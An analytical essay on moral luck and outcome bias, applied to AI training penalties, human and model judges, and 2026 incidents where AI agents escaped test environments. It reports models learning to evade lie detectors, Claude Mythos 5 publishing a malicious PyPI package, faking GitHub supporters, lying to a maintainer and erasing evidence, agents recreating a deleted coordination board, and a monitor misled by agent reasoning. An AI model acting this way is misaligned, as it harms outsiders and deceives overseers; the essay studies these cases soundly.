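Some training methods also rescale the scores, so the comparison between 20 points and 1 is only a guide. One is GRPO, which Cundy and Gleave used in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). The model gives several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO scores each relative to the others. Suppose all eight responses attempt the deletion and one succeeds. If only the success loses points, the seven failures score above average, and training makes them slightly more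 likely. Raising the deduction from 20 to 1,000 would not help, because the usual rescaling cancels the increase. Deducting a point from all eight would not help either, because their scores would still be equal. Under this method, a penalty on every attempt works only if some responses in the group make no attempt.

### Whether penalties reduce misconduct or hide it

The calculation assumes that the developer notices every attempt. Real detectors miss some, so a penalty might teach a model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. Much of the research on this problem concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

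Penalties can work when detection is good. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers deducted a fixed amount whenever they detected reward hacking. The models hacked less and continued to improve at the real task. The effect carried over to programming problems outside the training exercise, where larger penalties reduced one model's hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. But the researchers had information about which responses were hacks that developers often lack.

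A developer can also add penalties as new hacks appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that does this and reports better responses in counselling and creative writing. The system can detect a hack only after it appears in the model's outputs, so it cannot prevent its first occurrence.

Other experiments give more reason to worry about concealment. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers instructed models not to hack but did not penalise hacking. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces an experiment in which a model trained on descriptions of a monitor kept concealing product defects, but the monitor caught it much less often.

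Cundy and Gleave tested how the quality of detection affects the result of training. Their models answered questions about a company and could admit an awkward fact or deny it. A detector examined each model's internal activity for signs of lying. The researchers assigned 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie, and used these values to generate the preferences the models learned from.

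When GRPO training used a detector that caught 95% of lies, the resulting model lied in 8% of a sample of responses. With a detector that caught only 57%, the model lied in 93%. Deception rose abruptly, to above 85%, once the detection rate fell below about 75%.

That threshold is surprisingly high. If the detector caught each lie at random with probability t, a lie would earn 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which is more than the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. The points affected training indirectly, but one third is still far below three quarters. The threshold was probably higher because detection was not random. The model could try different responses during training and learn which kinds of lie the detector missed. Lewis required that an offender not know the result of her lottery before deciding whether to commit the crime, and a detector with predictable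 weaknesses does not meet that condition.

Cundy and Gleave also found less deception when training kept the model close to an honest starting version. Another method, DPO, trains the model on a fixed set of examples instead of its own attempts, which gives it less opportunity to discover what the detector misses. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The experiments used one dataset and fairly small models, and the researchers are unsure whether the results would hold for much larger ones. They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has merely adapted to the detector used in training.

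## Experiments on how people judge harm that did not happen

Several arguments in the dispute over Pat and Jill depend on what people ordinarily think, including Nagel's about the careless drivers and Kadish's for caution about reform. Psychologists have tested how people judge such cases by giving them stories that differ only in their outcomes.

### Outcome bias

In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster reported that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when it did more damage. Baron and Hershey pointed out in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) that this need not be a mistake, because severe damage can be evidence of carelessness. They therefore told their participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and asked them to rate the quality of the decision instead of responsibility. If the outcome still affected the ratings,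 they counted this as outcome bias.

In one case given to students, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Average advantage of a good outcome |
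|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions, from −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 25 of the same people | Physicians' future competence, from 0 to 100 | 3.4 |

In the third experiment, even outcomes that never happened affected the ratings. A man who took a guaranteed $200 instead of gambling for $300 was rated 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won.

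In a fifth experiment, with 111 students, bad decisions turned out well and good ones turned out badly. Participants imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 each. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, while the mystery deck had an unknown mixture. In two versions, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. When the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. When she lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less, although switching had been the better choice.

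Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The outcome's effect on how people evaluated the decision had a Cohen's d of 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

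Baron and Hershey found the bias even in students who said that outcomes should not count. Aiyer and colleagues found the same (d = 0.64), but only 44 of their participants held that view. When they asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants answered this after rating a decision whose outcome they knew, so some may have been defending their rating. Still, the answers suggest that not everyone who judges by results is breaking a rule they accept.

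These experiments concern the quality of decisions rather than guilt. An objectivist can agree that a patient's death does not make the physician's decision worse and still think that Jill deserves more blame than Pat. However, the experiments make people's reactions weaker evidence of what Jill deserves. Outcomes affect our judgments even where they are plainly irrelevant, so they could also affect our judgments of blame without being relevant to blame.

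### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked about moral judgments directly. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed she would, and whether she did. He wrote a version for every combination in each of eight settings. Each participant read one story from each setting, so nobody saw both the lucky and unlucky versions of the same story. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved and how much punishment.

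The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained. The remaining variation came from combinations of factors and from error.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People therefore judged an attempt that failed by chance to be nearly as wrong as one that succeeded, but thought the agent deserved noticeably less blame and punishment. This is a problem for Tiffany's argument that a death increases blame by making the act more wrong, because Cushman's participants assigned more blame for harm without judging the act much more wrong. Tiffany could reply that asking how wrong someone's "behavior" was leads people to consider the welding rather than the burn.

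In another experiment, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. Participants blamed Jenny less and wanted to punish her less than when her partner escaped injury altogether. Her intention is the same in both versions and she harms nobody in either, so neither subjectivism nor objectivism gives a reason to treat her differently.

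Cushman's explanation is that people sometimes start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and sometimes start from an action and consider what the agent had in mind. When Jenny's partner has a burned hand, people ask who caused the burn, find that it was not Jenny, and partly excuse her. When there is no burn, they consider only her intention. If this is right, some of people's leniency towards failed attempts comes from looking for who caused a harm, which can mislead them about what the agent deserves.

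### Punishing accidents with real money

*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) studied what people do instead of what they say they would do. Two players divided $10. Player 1 chose one of three dice and rolled it. On the first die, four faces gave her all the money, one split it equally, and one gave everything to Player 2. The second die usually produced an equal split, and the third usually gave everything to Player 2. Her choice of die therefore showed what she was trying to do, but chance determined the result. Player 2 could then raise or lower her payoff by up to $9, at no cost to himself.

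The experiment involved 180 people, with 30 pairs in each of three conditions. In the main condition, Player 2's response was on average $4.29 lower after a selfish result than after an equal split, but only $1.47 lower when Player 1 had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. Eleven of the 30 responders considered only the result, 14 considered both the result and the choice of die, and nobody considered only the choice. The other five gave the full $9 whatever happened.

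Some of this was probably an attempt to even out the money. In a second condition, Player 1 had to roll a die on which all three results were equally likely, so she had no control over the result. Player 2's response was still $2.17 lower after a selfish result than after an equal one, which is about half of the $4.29. The other half appeared only when Player 1 had some control over the result, and it looks more like Player 2 holding her responsible for an accident.

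Player 2 might also want to avoid a selfish partner. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a version of the game in which some players can punish or reward their partner, while others can only decide whether to play with the same partner again. The researchers predicted that the second group would respond only to the choice of die, because intentions are a better guide to future behaviour than accidents. That would be sensible, but people may not do it consistently. In Baron and Hershey's card experiment, participants were less willing to rely on someone after she had been unlucky.

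### Comparing the lucky and the unlucky

In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested whether people judge a lucky and an unlucky careless agent differently when they read about both rather than only one. Participants who read only about the unlucky agent judged more harshly than those who read only about the lucky one. But most participants who read about both judged the two equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. The outcome still had more effect on their judgments about punishment.

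Hindsight may explain part of this change. Baron and Hershey cite experiments from 1975 in which Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. Someone who reads only about a fatal accident may conclude that the risk was obvious and the agent very careless. Reading about the lucky agent too makes it clear that both took the same risk. Outcomes can also affect what people believe about an agent's state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) call this "backwards inference" in *Mental states*. In either case, the harsher judgment would rest on a belief about the agent's fault, as Richards suggested, as well as on the harm.

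Comparing the agents may not make people's judgments more accurate. Participants who see two stories that differ only in the ending may feel they ought to give the same answer to both. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

Comparing cases did not remove the effect in the dice game either. Player 2 had to decide in advance how to respond to all nine combinations of die and result, so he could easily have treated accidental and deliberate selfishness differently, but most responders still gave more weight to the result. This fits Kneer and Machery's finding that punishment is harder to separate from outcomes than blame is. However, the players were also reacting to their own losses, and people may find it easier to ignore luck when it has not harmed them.

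### Blaming a robot less when harm follows

Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people judge machines in the same way in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They asked 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one of 12 versions of the story, which differed in three ways.

- **The agent.** Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions.
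- **Knowledge.** Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not.
- **Outcome.** In a dry season, the fertiliser severely polluted the groundwater and many people became seriously ill. In a rainy season, the rain diluted it and nobody suffered.

The weather is outcome luck. When Jarvis knows about the pollution, the case resembles recklessness more than an attempt, because nothing in the story suggests that Jarvis wants to make anyone ill.

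Knowledge had by far the largest effect, explaining 22% of the variation in blame and 19% of the variation in wrongness after allowing for the other factors. Across all three agents, the outcome explained 1.8% of the variation in wrongness and had no significant effect on blame. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as to say that the employee did. They did not prefer the more cautious statement that the robot "had information" about it.

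But the effect of the outcome on blame depended on the agent. When people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not Jarvis knew about the pollution. They also blamed the robot less when people became ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. Harm increased blame for the employee and the company when Jarvis did not know about the pollution, but made no significant difference when Jarvis knew.

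The evidence is strong that outcomes affected blame differently for the robot than for the other agents. If there were no real difference, a difference that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments. The evidence that harm reduced blame for the robot is much weaker. The corresponding probability was 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it did not, and the usual threshold is 0.05. With only about 43 people reading each version and so many possible comparisons, a result as close to the threshold as 0.047 could easily be due to chance.

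Stuart and Kneer offer three tentative explanations, and favour the first.

1. When a robot causes serious harm, people want to find a human who is really responsible, so they hesitate to let the robot take the blame. When nobody suffers, they have less reason to look for anyone else.
2. People use blame to change behaviour. After a near miss, they want the robot to act more carefully next time, but after real harm they want to correct the humans behind it.
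3. People sometimes blame a wrongdoer in order to make an example of it. Switching off one robot would not deter other robots, so people look for a human whose punishment would deter other humans.

The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not ask participants how much they blamed the robot's owner or designer. When people became ill, participants who had read that the robot knew about the pollution were also somewhat less willing to agree that it knew. Stuart and Kneer suspect that this doubt led participants to blame the robot less. If so, the harm made the robot seem less culpable, and participants were not simply excusing a wrong they believed it had knowingly committed.

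If developers used people's blame as a training signal, this effect could mean that a robot received a smaller penalty when its risky actions caused harm, which would give it an incentive to prefer the more harmful ones. This would be even worse than penalising only successful misconduct, where harm increases the penalty. Developers could avoid the problem by not using raw blame as a score.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) does not replicate the inverse effect. In three studies of harmful decisions by AI systems, with 1,153 participants in total, people blamed designers and users more when the decision was more harmful, but the degree of harm had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI system itself. Blame for the system depended mostly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. The studies used different stories from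 Stuart and Kneer's, so they do not directly contradict those results. They support the idea that people look for a responsible human when an AI causes harm, but not the more surprising claim that people also blame the machine less.

People do not always treat AI systems more leniently, either. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared AI and human decision-makers in bail cases. In two experiments with 200 people each, it reported that participants blamed the two to a similar degree. An inverse outcome effect in how people judge machines is therefore possible but not established.

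### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to evaluate what AI agents have done, for example by having a model read a record of an agent's actions and decide whether the agent behaved acceptably. If such a judge had outcome bias, it would rate the same forbidden command as less serious when an access check happened to block it. One could test for this by adapting Baron and Hershey's method. The judge would read two versions of a record that differed only in the last line, where the command either worked or failed, and would rate the agent's decision to issue it.

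*trajectory-judge* (2026) tests whether language models acting as judges can detect faults in an agent's process that leave its final reply unchanged. An agent that attempts a forbidden deletion, fails, and then completes its task normally could give the same final reply as one that never made the attempt. Some tests of agents compare only the final state of a database, and these would also miss the attempt. Overlooking a failed attempt is a different error from noticing it and excusing it, but a developer who reads only the judge's verdict could not tell which had occurred.

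Irrelevant information can also change a judge's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an agent that had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. Two AI judges checked the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also received a false warning from a supposed expert failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is confirmation bias rather than outcome bias, and the warning was false, whereas a report that an attack failed would be true. Still, the example shows that a judge with access to the facts may not base its verdict on them.

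Language models may not repeat the human pattern. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people largely agreed about whether patients were responsible for harmful behaviour, but the models were less likely to conclude that a patient deserved to lose access to treatment. Cushman found that outcomes affect people's judgments of wrongness and punishment differently. A model could match people on one and not the other, so developers would need to test each separately.

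### What the experiments can settle about desert

These findings weaken some arguments for outcome luck. Nagel's claim that we blame the unlucky driver much more is true of many people who hear about only one driver, but less true of people who hear about both. Anyone who defends the present law by appealing to ordinary moral opinion has to say which of these opinions counts. A jury hears about one defendant, so judging one case at a time is closer to real life, but that does not make it more reliable.

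If people blame the unlucky driver more because they overestimate the risk he took, the difference in blame rests on a factual mistake. Even an objectivist, who thinks that causing a death adds to what someone deserves, should want to correct it. The same applies to Jenny, whom people partly excuse because her partner happened to touch another piece of hot metal. But an objectivist can reject these judgments and still hold that view. The experiments don't show that every reaction to harm is a mistake of this kind.

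Feinberg's point that popularity is no evidence of truth also applies to the subjectivist belief that the two drivers are equally blameworthy. Kneer and Machery's participants may have judged more carefully after comparing the agents, but they could still have been wrong about what the agents deserved. Stuart and Kneer accept that people who blame a robot could be wrong too.

The experiments are more useful as a guide to reviewing decisions. Baron and Hershey found that knowing about outcome bias is not enough to eliminate it, and they suggest re-examining a bad result from the decision-maker's position at the time. A developer could go further and ask reviewers, human or AI, to rate an agent's choice before they learn whether it succeeded. An objectivist could also accept this procedure, because the reviewers could still consider the harm in a second step.

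## AI attacks that succeeded and AI attacks that failed in 2026

Two attacks by the same AI model, Claude Mythos 5, look at first like the case of Pat and Jill. In one, the model published a malicious software package, which outside computers installed. In the other, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the person in charge of the project refused the code. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, disclosed the first attack on 30 July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed the second on 4 August.

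Both attacks began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer network and find hidden data, called the flag. Testers use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack, so they had switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking. Nobody had asked the model to attack anyone outside the exercise.

### The package that outside computers installed

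Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first attack. The instructions stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The model reached the real internet after about 30 of its 1,881 actions. It soon decided to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python software, and to wait for a user at the fictional company to install it.

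The model spent most of the session getting an account. At one point it looked unsuccessfully for money to pay for a phone number. After about 1,400 actions it published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another package.

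Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are dangerous. The damage could have been much greater if ordinary programmers had installed the package during that hour. The model was apparently still looking for the flag when the session ended, so even the successful attack had not achieved its purpose.

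### The code that a maintainer refused

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, because a human attacker would have one. It tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

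Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent began by trying the permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

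The agent hid malicious code in a change it proposed to the project and invented several people to support the change. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that these fake supporters posted endorsements and emailed the developers. When another GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed to have included the malware by accident. It then arranged more endorsements and timed them to look independent. According to XenoSpectrum, it also pretended to have fixed the code while trying to add the malicious part again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent continued until it reached the test's limit on text.

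In other runs, agents guessed passwords, uploaded malware to a file-sharing service and left hidden instructions for AI systems that review code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances but caused no real-world harm. It added that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

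### Why the two attacks are not a test of luck

Pat and Jill differ only in where their bullets went. The two attacks by Mythos 5 differ in several other ways.

| | The published package | The refused code |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Open by mistake, and the model's instructions said it had none | Open on purpose |
| **Permitted methods** | The model turned to the real internet early | The model tried them first |
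| **Human approval** | Nobody had to approve the package | A maintainer had to approve the code |
| **Concealment** | Anthropic found none | False supporters, altered records and a false excuse |
| **Result** | 15 systems installed it, and the model entered one database | No harm found |
| **End of the run** | Time limit | Text limit |

The failed attack looks worse than the successful one in its concealment, but that difference is partly a result of the failure. The agent rewrote its records and made its excuse after someone had exposed the malware. Nobody confronted the model about the PyPI package during the run, so it had fewer occasions to lie. It also had no reviewer to persuade, so it had no reason to invent supporters.

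This is circumstantial luck, like that of Nagel's concentration camp officer. Mythos 5 might have lied about the package too if a programmer had challenged it. Few people would blame someone for lies she had no occasion to tell, although Zimmerman might. A developer trying to predict the model's behaviour has more reason to take seriously the possibility that it would have lied.

The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. Anthropic found that the model did not try to hide evidence of what it had done, but a malicious package still deceives anyone who installs it believing it is ordinary software. The Record reports AISI's view that the earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI did not involve deception aimed at people. That seems right if such deception means lying to a particular person in conversation, as the agent on GitHub did.

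Another difference is that Pat fires once, while the agent on GitHub could have stopped each time someone objected but kept going. If the maintainer had approved the code immediately, the attack would have succeeded and the agent would have told fewer lies. In a case like this, a failed attack gives the wrongdoer time to make more wrongful choices, so even a subjectivist could judge it more harshly than a quick success.

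### Attempt or recklessness

No court could try Mythos 5, but legal categories help describe what it did. An attempt normally requires an intention to bring about the wrongful result. In both attacks, the model clearly aimed to run malicious code on someone else's computer, but it is unclear whether it aimed at the computers of real people.

In the reasoning it wrote before each action, Mythos 5 usually described the internet as part of the simulation. It called the people it targeted on GitHub "personas". Someone who sincerely believed she was hacking characters in a game would not be trying to hack anyone real.

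But the model had noticed signs that its belief might be false. Before registering with PyPI, it observed that the site's defences seemed like those of the real internet. It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real index would be a real and unacceptable attack, but concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. This resembles recklessness as the *Model Penal Code* defines it, since the model identified a serious risk and disregarded it. Anthropic uses "recklessness" differently, to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, whether or not the model is aware of the risk.

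It is hard to establish whether Mythos 5 knew the systems were real. Anthropic showed the outputs the model had received during the run, one at a time, to separate copies of it, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases. It also never tested systematically whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent. The model may have missed evidence it should have noticed, or it may have favoured whichever conclusion let it continue. We would not readily excuse Nagel's driver if, because he was in a hurry, he had persuaded himself that his brakes were fine.

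The model's beliefs about the GitHub maintainer are no easier to determine. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave bad reasons for thinking he was simulated. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In simulated replays, the model often kept attacking even in cases where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people.

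The agent's lies to the maintainer show that it was trying to get him to accept the code. They don't show whether it thought he was real, because it would have had to fool a simulated reviewer as well. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

There is good evidence that Mythos 5 intended to break into computers, but weaker evidence that it intended to harm anyone real. Recklessness towards real people seems the better description of both attacks. For a human defendant, the distinction between intention and recklessness could decide how much the outcome mattered. If she knew the maintainer was real, she could be guilty of an attempt even though he refused her code, but if she was only reckless about whether he was real, his refusal might leave her with little or no criminal liability, like Duff's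 reckless person who wounds nobody.

Judging an agent by its beliefs is also risky in practice if the judge relies on the agent's own account of them. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews runs after they finish, on the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

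### How Anthropic and AISI judged the attacks

Anthropic changed its mind about the successful attack. On 30 July it described the PyPI attack and two other incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By 9 September it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It now called the incidents serious and was most concerned about Mythos 5.

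Anthropic's first comment on the failed attack was also mainly about testing. In a statement in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Its 23 October assessment was much more critical of the model, describing the agent's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case as comparable in seriousness to the PyPI attack, but thought the agent had departed somewhat less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first.

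A comparable rating for an attack that harmed nobody fits the subjectivist view, but an objectivist could give the same rating. If the intrusion made the PyPI attack worse and the lies made the GitHub attack worse, the two attacks might be about equally grave.

How Anthropic compared its successful attacks with one another is better evidence that it was not ranking them by harm. The September assessment covered four incidents, including these two:

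- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user account.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. It had already tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times.

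Opus 4.7 arguably affected ordinary people more than Mythos 5, whose package seems to have reached only security scanners. Anthropic still considered the Mythos 5 incident worse, because that model had ignored strong evidence that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic was least concerned about Opus 4.6, largely because it tried to stop. Criminal codes that recognise voluntary abandonment make a similar allowance, but only for people who actually give up the crime.

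These rankings follow the models' reasoning and choices more closely than the damage. However, Anthropic was diagnosing problems in its models, not judging what they deserved. An objectivist can agree that a model's reasoning is better evidence of its future behaviour than the identity of its victims. A separate part of the assessment looks for milder cases of biased reasoning during training, and there Anthropic defined severity by outcome.

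AISI treated the failed attack as serious from the beginning, on the grounds that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new. It again called the incident serious in an October post on its investigation (AISI, 2026), although no real-world harm had resulted.

Some outside experts focused more on the humans involved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. People had built the agents to find weaknesses in software and had placed them in flawed or permissive environments. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them their tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worries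 more about the agents. Models from several developers have behaved similarly, even though all of these developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

Mitchell and Hobbhahn can both be right. Agents that hack outsiders when a test goes wrong need better training, and testers who give them internet access need to monitor them. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, harm seemed to lead people to look for a responsible human, but in this case the experts were looking for one after an attack that had harmed nobody.

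### Attempts on three government websites

Reports of attacks on government websites in three countries allow another comparison, though the evidence is thinner. Much of it comes from Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems. Ortutay's Associated Press article *A timeline of developments in AI safety* summarises what the governments, Transluce and OpenAI said.

| Website | What happened | How certain is the link to OpenAI? |
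|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An agent got in on 18 June | Near certain, because OpenAI accepted that its models had acted in ways it did not intend |
| The civil rights office of the US Education Department | An attempt failed | Probable, because Transluce said the agents appeared to come from OpenAI |
| Library and Archives Canada | Attempts on 28 May and 9 June apparently failed | Possible, because Transluce saw similar tactics but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI |

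The successful intrusion received the strongest official response. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then made the breach public on 24 September. The Canadian government said that it knew of the reports and that there was no sign anyone had compromised its systems. OpenAI gave Canadian officials an initial briefing and said it was reviewing the findings.

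The outcome is only one possible reason for this difference. Albanese could hold a particular company to account, but nobody had firmly established who was behind the Canadian attempts. He also complained about how long OpenAI took to reveal the intrusion. The Australian portal held only combined figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had been accessed, so the successful attack may have done little more damage than the failed ones.

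It is also unclear why the other attempts failed. Transluce described those in Canada as rudimentary, which suggests they failed more from lack of ability than from bad luck. If a website's defences stopped the agents instead, a developer would draw different lessons.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the search for other incidents

A successful attack prompted the search that uncovered the PyPI package. In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported an intrusion into its systems and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. OpenAI had been testing the AI with reduced safeguards in what should have been an isolated environment, but the AI used stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

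Hundreds of agents had coordinated the work through a message board to do better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later said the agents had shared login details and assignments for weeks through one of its internal software systems. The company rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents recreated the board by another method. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that Altman called this the most severe incident OpenAI had seen.

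Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found the PyPI attack and two other incidents. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing as serious except a fourth incident it had identified in August. AISI discovered its failed attack when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

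Outcomes can therefore affect which misconduct people find, even if they judge failed and successful misconduct equally once they find it. A successful break-in gives the victim a reason to investigate and other companies a reason to check their records, while a failed attempt may give nobody a reason to look.

### How quickly the incidents became public

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely saying that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

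The model sent the tip, but the spam filter blocked it. If it had got through, detectives might have wasted time on it or suspected an innocent person. But nothing suggests that the model aimed to mislead an investigation, so the case is better described as carelessness or recklessness than as an attempt. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

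The table shows how long several incidents took to become public, measured from the last day of the activity. For the Canadian attempts, it gives both dates instead.

| Incident | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | The main attack failed | 7 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | The tip had no effect | 83 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | The agent got in | 98 days |
| Library and Archives Canada | The attempts apparently failed | 111 and 123 days |
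| Three companies that Google's Gemini model hacked | The agent got in | About four months |

Successful attacks were not disclosed faster than failed ones in these cases. The fastest disclosure was of a failed attack, which AISI's own staff noticed while the tests were still running. Google confirmed its model's three intrusions, which took place during security tests in May, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The table has too few cases to show what usually determines the delay, but early detection seems to have mattered more than whether the attack succeeded.

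### What the testers and companies changed

AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding monitoring during tests and changing how it designs them. The government department responsible for AISI did not immediately respond when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act*.

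Anthropic responded to the successful and the failed attack together. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also built a monitor that can block an agent's attempt to leave a test environment before it takes effect, and asked outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution. An agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted limits.

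These measures suit both attacks, whatever one thinks about outcome luck, because an open internet connection and a lack of live monitoring made both possible. The two disclosures were only five days apart, so we cannot tell whether Anthropic would have done as much after the failed attack alone.

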